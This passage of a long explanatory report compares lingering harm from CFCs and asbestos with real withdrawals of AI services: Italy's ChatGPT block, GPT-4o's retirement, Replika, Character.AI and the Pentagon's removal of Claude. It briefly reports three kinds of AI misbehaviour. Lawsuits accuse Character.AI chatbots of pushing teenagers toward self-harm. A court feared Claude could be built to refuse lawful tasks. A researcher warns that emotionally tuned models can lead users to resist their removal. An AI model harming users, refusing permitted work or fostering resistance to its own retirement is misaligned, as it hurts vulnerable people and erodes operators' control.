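Much of that gas came from banks, which are the CFCs still sealed in old refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The Protocol controls production and consumption, so it does not require anyone to recover gas made legally in 1985 that is now in the wall of a house.

Nobody can measure the banks directly, so Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) estimated them with a Bayesian model in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone*. The model started with plausible ranges for how much CFC factories had made and how quickly each kind of product leaks, then gave more weight to the combinations that matched emissions inferred from the atmosphere. The estimated banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were larger than recent international assessments had suggested, and large enough to explain much of the current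 emissions of both.

If nobody recovers these banks, they could delay the healing of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and would add the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For comparison, the review *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the European Union's pledged cuts for 2019–2030 at about 7 billion tonnes.

The delay is avoidable in principle, because technicians can drain a refrigerator and destroy the gas. The gas in foam is harder to recover, because the foam is spread through buildings and landfills. The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 countries list their banks and plan for collection and disposal. The banks keep leaking while countries plan, so there is less gas to collect each year.

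### The illegal CFC-11

The CFC-11 banks that Lickley and colleagues estimated could not explain a rise in emissions after 2012. Governments had reported that production ended by the start of 2010, so the amount of the gas in the atmosphere should have been falling faster each year, but by 2013 the decline had slowed.

Scientists could tell because two networks, one run by NOAA and the other by an international group called AGAGE, measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites. They can calculate yearly emissions from the change in concentration, the amount of the gas in the air and how fast it breaks down. Emissions rose from an average of about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in 2014–2018. The scientists announced the problem in 2018.

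Remote stations show how much gas is entering the air but are poor at showing where it comes from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced it in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where polluted air from the mainland arrives in plumes. They combined the size of each plume with wind models to locate the source. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

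Leaks from old foam might have produced a similar plume, so other chemicals helped to distinguish new production from leaks. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 alongside it. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013 and fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. That order is consistent with a factory shutting down while products already made kept leaking CFC-11.

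By 2019 eastern China's emissions of CFC-11 had dropped from about 15,000 tonnes a year to 5,000, and global emissions had dropped to about 52,000. Park and colleagues suggest that prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may explain the fall. It took about five years to spot the breach and roughly one more to bring emissions back down.

The illegal production also left a new bank, because much of the gas probably went into foam. NOAA's estimate of the bank's size worldwide is very uncertain, at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. The modelling study *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* put the delay at about two years if the gas went into foam and production wound down over a decade. Production seems to have fallen much faster, so the real delay should be shorter.

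The regions behind the rest of the global increase are unknown because large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby. The estimated size of the breach also depends on how long CFC-11 is assumed to last in the atmosphere. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, concluded that CFC lifetimes are probably shorter than the standard values. If so, it takes more emissions to explain the same concentration. They estimated unexpected emissions of 23,200 tonnes of CFC-11 and 18,300 tonnes of CFC-12 a year in 2014–2016. In its 2022 assessment, the treaty's science panel could not say whether all the unexpected emissions had ended.

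The breach is still the best evidence that the treaty's parties can enforce it. Evidence of the breach came from outside the treaty's reporting system, which showed zero production throughout.

### Feedstocks, the legal leak

A feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up in making another one. HCFC-22, for example, is a raw material for non-stick coatings. The negotiators exempted feedstocks from the limits because they assumed that plants would release only 0.5% of what they produced and that production would decline.

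Both assumptions were wrong. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate typical emissions at 3.6% of production. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*. For every 1,000 tonnes of feedstock used in 2000, the old assumption allowed for 5 tonnes of emissions. By 2024, use had grown to 2,630 tonnes, and 3.6% of that is about 95 tonnes.

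Reimann and colleagues projected emissions to 2100 at the present rate and compared the result with a case in which plants released only 0.5%. The higher rate delayed ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). This scenario would change if plants fixed their leaks or demand for the end products fell. The 7 years cannot be added to the 6 from banks, because the figure for banks refers to the hole over Antarctica.

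The parties have known about the problem for some time, but in November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstocks, IISD reported. They have been almost as cautious about HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22. The science panel's 2022 assessment found that its emissions were up to eight times larger than expected. The parties responded in November 2026 by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

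The Montreal Protocol has never controlled some other ozone-depleting chemicals, including the solvent dichloromethane. China's emissions of it grew from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. If world emissions stayed at their 2019 level, they could delay the Antarctic ozone layer's recovery by around five years. But dichloromethane lasts less than six months in the air, so its harm, unlike that of CFCs, would fade soon after emissions stopped.

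### The ozone layer now

Of the three substances, CFCs offer the best chance of undoing the damage itself. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone out of oxygen, so the ozone layer refills as chlorine declines. Its recovery doesn't help people who have already developed skin cancer from the extra ultraviolet light. The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, measured against levels before the hole appeared.

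The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026. If the Antarctic date holds, recovery there will come 79 years after the treaty was signed.

The size of the ozone hole is a noisy measure of progress because it depends on each year's weather as well as on chlorine. Scientists define the hole as the area south of 40°S where ozone is below 220 Dobson units. In 2025 it was one of the smallest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tons in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026).

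The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October. NOAA attributes its size to a polar vortex that was unusually large and strong because the weather systems that normally disturb it were weak in August and September. The hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with as much chlorine as in 2000. Sustainability Online's *Antarctic ozone hole closes after reaching third-highest area on record* (2026) reports that Europe's Copernicus service ranked the hole higher, based on its largest area on any one day. Copernicus also found that the hole was fairly shallow for its size, which fits a slow recovery.

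Outside the Antarctic, recovery is harder to see. Ozone across most of the globe was still 2% below its 1964–1980 average in 2017–2020 and had been rising by only about 0.3% a decade, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. The 2022 assessment reported low confidence in the evidence that the ozone column as a whole was recovering there, although the upper stratosphere was clearly improving.

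Detecting changes this small takes decades of consistent measurement, and monitoring is getting weaker. The network of ground stations that track ozone is shrinking, according to WMO (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). The 2022 assessment warned that several satellite instruments would retire within a few years, without replacements in place. In November 2026 the parties discussed building new stations to measure the controlled gases, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. Until they agree, emissions from another illegal factory could appear in the global figures without anyone being able to trace them.

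## Asbestos: deaths that follow a ban by decades

Lungs scarred by asbestos do not heal the way the ozone layer does once chlorine declines, and doctors can seldom cure the cancers the fibres cause. Dozens of countries have banned asbestos, but in some of them yearly deaths stayed high or kept rising for decades afterwards, because the people dying had breathed the fibres long before.

### How the fibres cause disease

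Asbestos is a group of six minerals that split into fibres thin enough to drift in the air and reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Immune cells start to swallow the fibres as they would bacteria, but the longest fibres do not fit inside a cell. The cells become inflamed and release substances that damage the tissue around them, including its DNA. The body cannot easily break the fibres down, so the damage can continue for many years.

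Repeated injury from asbestos fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing steadily harder. DNA damage in the airways can lead to lung cancer. Fibres that reach the membrane around the lungs can cause mesothelioma, which kills about half of patients within a year of diagnosis.

Mesothelioma takes so long to appear partly because a cell usually needs several separate mutations before it becomes cancerous. *Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality* (Mazurek, Syamlal and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical delay of 20 to 40 years between first exposure and the disease, and a maximum of 71. Somebody who started work in a shipyard at 18 might fall ill at 45 or at 80, perhaps long after the yard had closed.

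Researchers use mesothelioma to follow the effects of asbestos over time because it has few other causes. Lung cancer is harder to trace to asbestos because smoking causes most cases, and the two risks roughly multiply. If smoking raised a person's risk tenfold and asbestos doubled it, a smoker who worked with asbestos would face about twenty times the risk of someone exposed to neither.

### Britain after its bans

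British industry used asbestos most heavily between 1950 and 1980, especially in shipbuilding and construction. The government banned blue and brown asbestos in 1986 and white asbestos in 1999.

In the early 1970s about 250 people a year died of mesothelioma in Great Britain. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), deaths averaged 2,508 a year in 2011–2020 and had fallen to 2,146 by 2024. Deaths therefore stayed near their peak until about 40 years after heavy use ended and 20 years after the last ban. Asbestos still kills around 5,000 people a year in Britain when lung cancer and asbestosis are included, according to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026).

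An ageing population accounts for only part of the increase. The age-adjusted death rate among men still doubled between 1984–86 and 2022–24. Most of the rise came from exposures before the bans began.

Statisticians can see the effect of lower exposure by comparing people of the same age who were born at different times. Men born in 1935–39, who were young when asbestos use peaked, have some of the highest death rates at any given age, and rates have tended to fall with each later group. Death rates among people under 75 have been falling for some time, but deaths above that age are still increasing and now make up more than 70% of the total.

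Asbestos fibres in lung tissue give an earlier sign of risk than deaths do. Among people born between 1945 and 1965, researchers found fewer fibres in those born later, which matched the fall in their mesothelioma rates up to the age of 50. People born more recently had fewer still, and most of them are too young to have developed the disease. These findings make the Health and Safety Executive's forecast of falling deaths through the 2030s more credible, although the agency expects deaths among women to stay level for most of the 2020s.

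### Falling rates and rising numbers in the United States

In the United States, the estimated number of new mesothelioma cases rose from 2,094 in 1990 to 2,675 in 2023. Over the same period, the age-standardised rate, which adjusts for changes in the population's mix of ages, fell by a third, from 0.64 to 0.43 cases per 100,000 people. Edwards, Jani and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Geographic, Temporal, and Sex-Specific Trends in Mesothelioma Burden in the United States*. They used yearly estimates for every state from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that models illness from death records, cancer registries and other data.

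An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a town has 10,000 people over 70, and 10 of them die of a disease each year. Thirty years later, each person's risk has dropped by 30%, but the town has 20,000 people over 70, so 14 die. Hospitals have to care for more patients, but the extra deaths are not evidence that exposure is getting worse.

Among American men, the mesothelioma rate rose by about 1.5% a year until 2000, then fell by 1.6% a year until 2011 and by 4.3% a year after that. Among women, the rate barely changed, but the number of cases rose by 64%. Using death certificates, Mazurek, Blackley and Weissman (2022) found in *Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality in Women* that women's deaths rose from 489 in 1999 to 614 in 2020, while their age-adjusted death rate fell.

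Edwards and colleagues suspect that many women breathed fibres at home or in public buildings. The same database attributes 92.6% of women's mesothelioma deaths to exposure at work, but this is weak evidence against their suspicion because the database had no measurements of exposure elsewhere. An earlier British study traced only about a third of women's cases to their own work or to living with an asbestos worker.

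### The 25-year estimate

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Global burden of lung cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure*, tried to measure how long a ban takes to reduce lung cancer. They lined up trends in 50 countries by the number of years since each had banned asbestos completely. New cases of lung cancer, and deaths from lung cancer that the Global Burden of Disease study attributes to asbestos, began to decline about 25 years after the ban. In Iceland the decline began after 27 years. In Germany, France and Italy the increase levelled off after about 20 years.

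The delay is plausible given what doctors know about latency, but the study's design cannot show that the bans caused the decline. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that smoking also fell in many of the same countries. Nobody can count asbestos deaths directly from death certificates, and the figures here are modelled using risk estimates that come mostly from rich countries.

Asbestos use often fell before governments banned it. *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma*, a comparison of 31 countries, dates the turning points in use to before the bans, though countries that adopted bans then cut their use about twice as fast as the others. *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)* compiles forecasts that mesothelioma deaths would peak between 2015 and 2018 in Denmark, Britain and the Netherlands, although Denmark banned asbestos in 1980, Britain banned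 the blue and brown varieties in 1986 and the Netherlands began its bans in 1991. If the timing of the peaks had depended on the dates of these bans, the peaks should have been spread over about eleven years, so the timing of peak exposure probably mattered more.

Comparing countries with and without bans can also mislead. At a 2024 conference, the researcher Wang-Zhong Li reported that countries with bans had higher death rates from asbestos than countries without them, according to Subramanian's *Positive Impact of Asbestos Bans on Burden of Asbestos-Related Lung Cancer*. The most likely explanation is that the countries that had used the most asbestos had both more deaths and more reason to ban it. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* cites research in which a country's asbestos use per person in the 1960s predicted its death rate in the early 2000s.

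### White asbestos and "controlled use"

Most of the asbestos sold today is chrysotile, or white asbestos. Its producers argue that countries can use it safely if factories control dust and workers wear protection. They also argue that it is much less dangerous than blue or brown asbestos.

The second argument is partly true. Huang and colleagues note that scientists generally consider chrysotile the less potent cause of cancer. But the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies all six types of asbestos as proven causes of cancer in humans. Counting only mesotheliomas also understates the danger, because the World Health Organization estimates that chrysotile causes about six lung cancers for every mesothelioma.

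A bigger weakness in the argument for controlled use is that asbestos does not stay in the factory. The Collegium Ramazzini, an international society of occupational health experts, calls controlled use unachievable in *The 18th Collegium Ramazzini statement* (2015). Builders saw asbestos sheets, plumbers drill through them, and demolition crews break them up decades later. A government would have to supervise all of these people for as long as the material lasted. One British study attributed 46% of mesotheliomas among men born in the 1940s to building work. Much of that exposure came from brown asbestos, so the figure cannot be used to predict how many people chrysotile will kill, but it shows how much exposure can happen outside factories.

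Other materials can replace asbestos in its main uses. Manufacturers can reinforce cement sheets with cellulose or polyvinyl alcohol fibres, nearly all of which are too thick to reach the deep lung, and builders can use clay tiles or metal roofing instead. Asbestos remains attractive because it is cheap and construction in poorer countries is growing. The Collegium also accuses the industry's lobbyists of using research to spread doubt, as the lead industry did.

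About 70 countries now have a complete ban on asbestos, but China, Russia and India still use large amounts. China is the second-largest consumer of chrysotile and the third-largest producer, according to Huang and colleagues. *Burden of Mesothelioma in China, 1990–2023* reports that the country's age-standardised rate of new mesothelioma cases rose slightly over that period. Brazil's Supreme Court banned asbestos in 2017, but production for export has continued in the state of Goiás.

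### A warning list that a few governments can block

No treaty phases out asbestos as the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs. The nearest thing is the Rotterdam Convention, which lists hazardous chemicals and requires exporters to respect an importing country's decision about whether to accept them. Listing a chemical does not ban it, as several delegates stressed about other chemicals at the 2025 meeting, according to the draft report (Rotterdam Convention, 2025).

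Members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met all the criteria for listing, but they add chemicals by consensus, so a few objectors can block a listing. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected that year. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* describes a later attempt, when critics accused seven countries, including Russia, India and Zimbabwe, of blocking the listing. Further attempts failed in 2017 and 2022.

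In 2023 supporters tried to get around the veto by proposing a separate list, applying only to countries that ratified it, for chemicals that had met the criteria but not won consensus. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). At the 2025 meeting in Geneva six countries opposed listing chrysotile, and the members put it on the agenda for their next meeting, planned for April 2027 in Panama City. Kazakhstan had proposed letting members drop any item they had failed to settle after three meetings, which could have ended the discussion of chrysotile, but it withdrew the proposal.

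Asbestos differs from CFCs partly for commercial reasons. DuPont could give up one refrigerant and sell the next, but a company that owns a chrysotile mine has no replacement to sell. Some importing countries have also opposed listing chrysotile. The Collegium blames lobbying and pressure from exporters, but importers also want cheap roofing and pipes.

### The United States: from the 1991 defeat to the 2024 rule

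The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. As *Asbestos Ban Under Fire* (2025) explains, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the agency to choose the least burdensome way to address a risk, and the judges found that it had not. The agency had to justify rejecting every milder measure, even for a substance whose dangers were well established. Congress removed that requirement in 2016.

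American asbestos use had meanwhile fallen sharply without a general ban. Federal limits began in the 1970s, and a 1973 Fifth Circuit decision in favour of an insulation worker opened the way to decades of lawsuits against manufacturers.

In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, including brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. The deadlines run from months to years. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the agency began to reconsider the rule in 2025, under a new administration, but gave up that July. Chemical industry associations asked the Fifth Circuit to strike down parts of the rule, while a steelworkers' union and a coalition of health groups and firefighters argued that the rule was too weak.

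On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. Engelhardt (2026), writing for the three judges, held that the court had no power to decide the case because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. The industry associations had not shown which affected companies belonged to them, and the union had not named any exposed workers.

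The long delay between exposure and disease made the firefighters' case particularly hard. One of their unions cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population, but the judges considered a raised risk of future disease too speculative to count as an injury. Someone who already has mesothelioma can prove an injury, but stricter limits on new asbestos would come too late to prevent it.

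The ban remains in force, although the court did not decide whether it is lawful. In September 2026, another panel of the same court had struck down the agency's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). Olin, one of the few American companies still using asbestos to make chlorine, dropped its own lawsuit in May and is asking the agency for two more years (Bloomberg Law, *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*).

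### The asbestos still in buildings

The 2024 rule does not cover the asbestos already in American homes, schools and workplaces. Mazurek and colleagues reported in 2017 that most current exposure to commercial asbestos in the United States happens when people maintain older buildings or remove asbestos from them.

Sealed, undamaged asbestos releases few fibres, but sawing, drilling or breaking it can release a great many. Removal can therefore expose workers and occupants to more asbestos than leaving it in place would, and careless removal can contaminate rooms that were previously safe. To limit these risks, crews seal off the area, wet the material to keep dust down, wear respirators and take the waste to special sites.

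Leaving asbestos in place also has risks, because materials weather and crack, and fires, storms and demolition can break them open without warning. The Collegium recommends recording and marking asbestos wherever it remains, and training and licensing the people who remove it. The records have to last as long as the building, because an electrician who drills into an unmarked panel in 2050 could fall ill in 2085.

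Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of AI to asbestos fits this part of the history best. A hospital or company that wanted to remove AI from its work would first have to find where it was being used, including inside products bought for other reasons.

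## Attempts to withdraw AI services already in use

Since 2023, a national regulator, a defence department and several AI companies have each taken away an AI service or feature that people were already using. These withdrawals are the nearest thing so far to a ban on AI already in use. None aimed to reduce dependence on AI, and most affected users could switch to a similar AI product, so the withdrawals are better evidence about changing suppliers than about giving up AI.

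### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. It had found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI itself switched the service off. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would defer to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023). TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reports that OpenAI refunded Italian subscribers and that deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini criticised the block.

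Italy's Garante was concerned with privacy and children, and its conditions for lifting the order against ChatGPT did not mention lost skills or reliance. The notice setting out those conditions, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), required OpenAI to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and correct or erase false statements about them. New users had to declare that they were adults, and OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce a system to keep out children under 13. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had done enough to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April.

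The legal case lasted much longer than the block. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the judges held that the case fell under the Irish regulator's authority because OpenAI had since set up its European base in Ireland. They did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

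### What happened to Italian programmers

The block gave economists a rare chance to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool. Many used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, because it records who changed what and when.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. For example, if the share of programmers active on a given day fell from 23% to 22% in Italy but rose from 23% to 24% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the block would be minus two percentage points. This estimate is right only if Italian programmers would otherwise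 have followed the same path as the rest, so Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the comparison for periods without a block, including the week before Easter 2022, and found almost no difference.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found no measurable change in overall output. Less experienced users (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their code. The gain then shrank. More experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (logged bugs and requests). They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not easily recognise, though they concede that it may just have distracted them.

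An earlier draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers in the sample published a release, and the block lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, but their total activity on GitHub did not fall. The 2024 paper replaced the draft and reports no such drop.

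Four days is a short time to judge work that can take months. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, covering the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after. The study counted new projects, saved changes to code and proposals for changes. By this measure, Italian output was 6.4% lower during the block than it would otherwise have been, and it returned to normal when ChatGPT became available again. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages during the block, although that result is statistically weak.

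The newest quarter of users lost 15.2% of their output. Bonabi and colleagues say these users had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, but the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that they did much worse. The longer window does not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a drop of about 8% among all users in the first week alone. They counted how much each person did, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything that day. The two teams also used different cutoffs for who counted as a beginner. Until someone reconciles the results, it would be unwise to rely on either team's finding about beginners.

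### Getting round the block

Many Italians looked for a way back to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on Google Trends' 100-point scale on the first working day after the block began. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are free, hard to block and disguise an internet connection. These figures show interest in getting round the block but don't measure how many people succeeded.

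Others could use a different tool. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Claude and Bard were also available, but according to the dates Bonabi and colleagues cite, both launched in Europe after the block had ended.

Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether programmers had switched to Copilot. If they had, the block should have reduced output less in projects using languages that Copilot supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others. They consider these results similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but switching would produce a difference in the same direction, so the test does not rule out switching.

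*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) examines about 15,000 Italian posts on X. The share with a negative tone rose from 34% in the week before the block to 61% during it, then fell to 36% afterwards. Tone is a rough guide to opinion of the block, because software would also have classed an angry post about OpenAI's use of personal data as negative. The researchers also read a random sample of 750 posts and found 100 arguments against the block and 52 for it. Critics mostly called it authoritarian, said it would hold Italy back, or thought it pointless because other companies already had everyone's data. Only 12 were worried about businesses that had come to use ChatGPT in their work.

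That small number is unsurprising, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and few firms could have reorganised around it or let their staff's skills fade. The averages in the studies of programmers also include people who had never used it and people who got round the block, so they probably understate what a committed user lost. A four-week block would probably be much more disruptive today.

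Investors seem to have expected a larger cost even then. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than those of similar European companies, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. A month of slightly lower output cannot explain a gap that large. Investors may have feared a longer block or further restrictions, or something else may have depressed those shares.

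### GPT-4o: a reprieve of six months

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In early 2026 the company announced that access would end in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and this time protest did not reverse the decision.

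Users objected to losing GPT-4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) sorted 1,482 posts by what users said they had lost. About 27% expressed personal attachment, such as friendship with the model. Other users had built their work around it, including one who called it a partner in a creative business. About 6% of posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Paying customers also resented losing the right to choose. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and English speakers who thought the new model reasoned less well.

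*Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgement of the new model's abilities. This explanation is too simple for the users who had lost a working tool. None of these studies can show how common either reaction was, because they sampled people who chose to comment publicly, and anyone who switched to GPT-5 without noticing had no reason to post.

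*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed a much larger set of roughly 57,000 posts. Some were about how much notice OpenAI had given, how fast it was retiring the model and whether a replacement was ready. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the same issues for CFCs through a published schedule, years of warning and exemptions for asthma inhalers. OpenAI could decide these matters alone, and in 2025 it changed its mind within days.

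Users' affection for the product has no real parallel among the chemicals. Drivers who wanted to keep leaded petrol were worried about their engines. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its removal, even if nobody intends it to. The lead and asbestos industries had to pay lobbyists, but users of a popular chatbot may lobby to keep it without being asked. In this case they lobbied against the company, which wanted to retire the model. A regulator that tried to withdraw a popular model against its maker's wishes would face opposition from both the company and its users.

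### Companions

Replika is an app in which users create an AI companion and talk to it, often for months or years. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic role play, and many users complained that their companion had become cold or turned into somebody else. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared what users wrote on Reddit before and after the removal. Afterwards, they used more words associated with bereavement and poor mental health, and wrote more often about refunds and their anger at the company. The comparison cannot prove that the update caused the distress, and active members of a forum are probably more attached than most users. The researchers also ran an experiment to test for cause, but its participants responded to a hypothetical update.

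The distress still matters when deciding how to withdraw a service. Removing lead from petrol did not harm its buyers, apart from a few with old engines. Taking away an AI companion may most hurt its heaviest users, who may also be the people a regulator most wants to protect. A gradual withdrawal might be kinder, but it would prolong whatever harm had prompted it.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, faced lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats and offered them tools for making stories instead. Adults kept the full service. Teenagers who lost access could try another chatbot, but it is unclear how many did.

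Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The platform was worth more running than closed, so bankruptcy alone, without a ban, was unlikely to end the service. On 2 December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its brand, apps and AI models, and that the service would continue (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. A court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go ahead (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

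Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their estimate that the company held private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general objected to what would happen to the data, which may remain even after a service closes.

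The sale is also some evidence against Cory Doctorow's prediction that AI will disappear from workplaces when the money to operate it runs out. The original company failed, but if the court approves the sale, a new owner will take over the models at a low price. This is only one companion app, and a buyer might not want a service that costs more to run than it earns. Still, a trained model costs little to copy and store, so it can remain in use after its developer fails.

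### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The largest known attempt to remove an AI system from an organisation began with a contract dispute. Anthropic let American national security agencies use its AI model, Claude, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon, which he runs, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and two days later the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on a later court opinion.

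On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, meaning that the military could not safely rely on it. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest, by 2 September. The administration also told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors to stop doing business with it, even on work unrelated to defence.

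Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, as *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports. Her order permanently blocked the measures challenged in that case, including the instruction to other agencies. But the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

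On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington decided a separate challenge, which concerned a determination under a 2018 procurement law. The judges voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's systems, including those that contractors run for it. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

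The Pentagon has to remove Claude from its systems, but the rest of the government is free to use it. The Pentagon dropped Claude because it wanted fewer restrictions on what it could do with AI. It was not trying to use less AI, and it could buy from Anthropic's competitors.

The removal still resembles asbestos work in that the department had to look for Claude in its contractors' systems as well as its own. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report from the day of the appeal ruling, says the decision lets the Pentagon "continue to remove" the models. The 180 days had run out more than three weeks earlier, so the removal was probably unfinished. To do without AI altogether, the department would have had to search for every supplier's models in the same way, then find people who could do the tasks the models had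 been doing.

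## Whether people keep the skills that AI takes over

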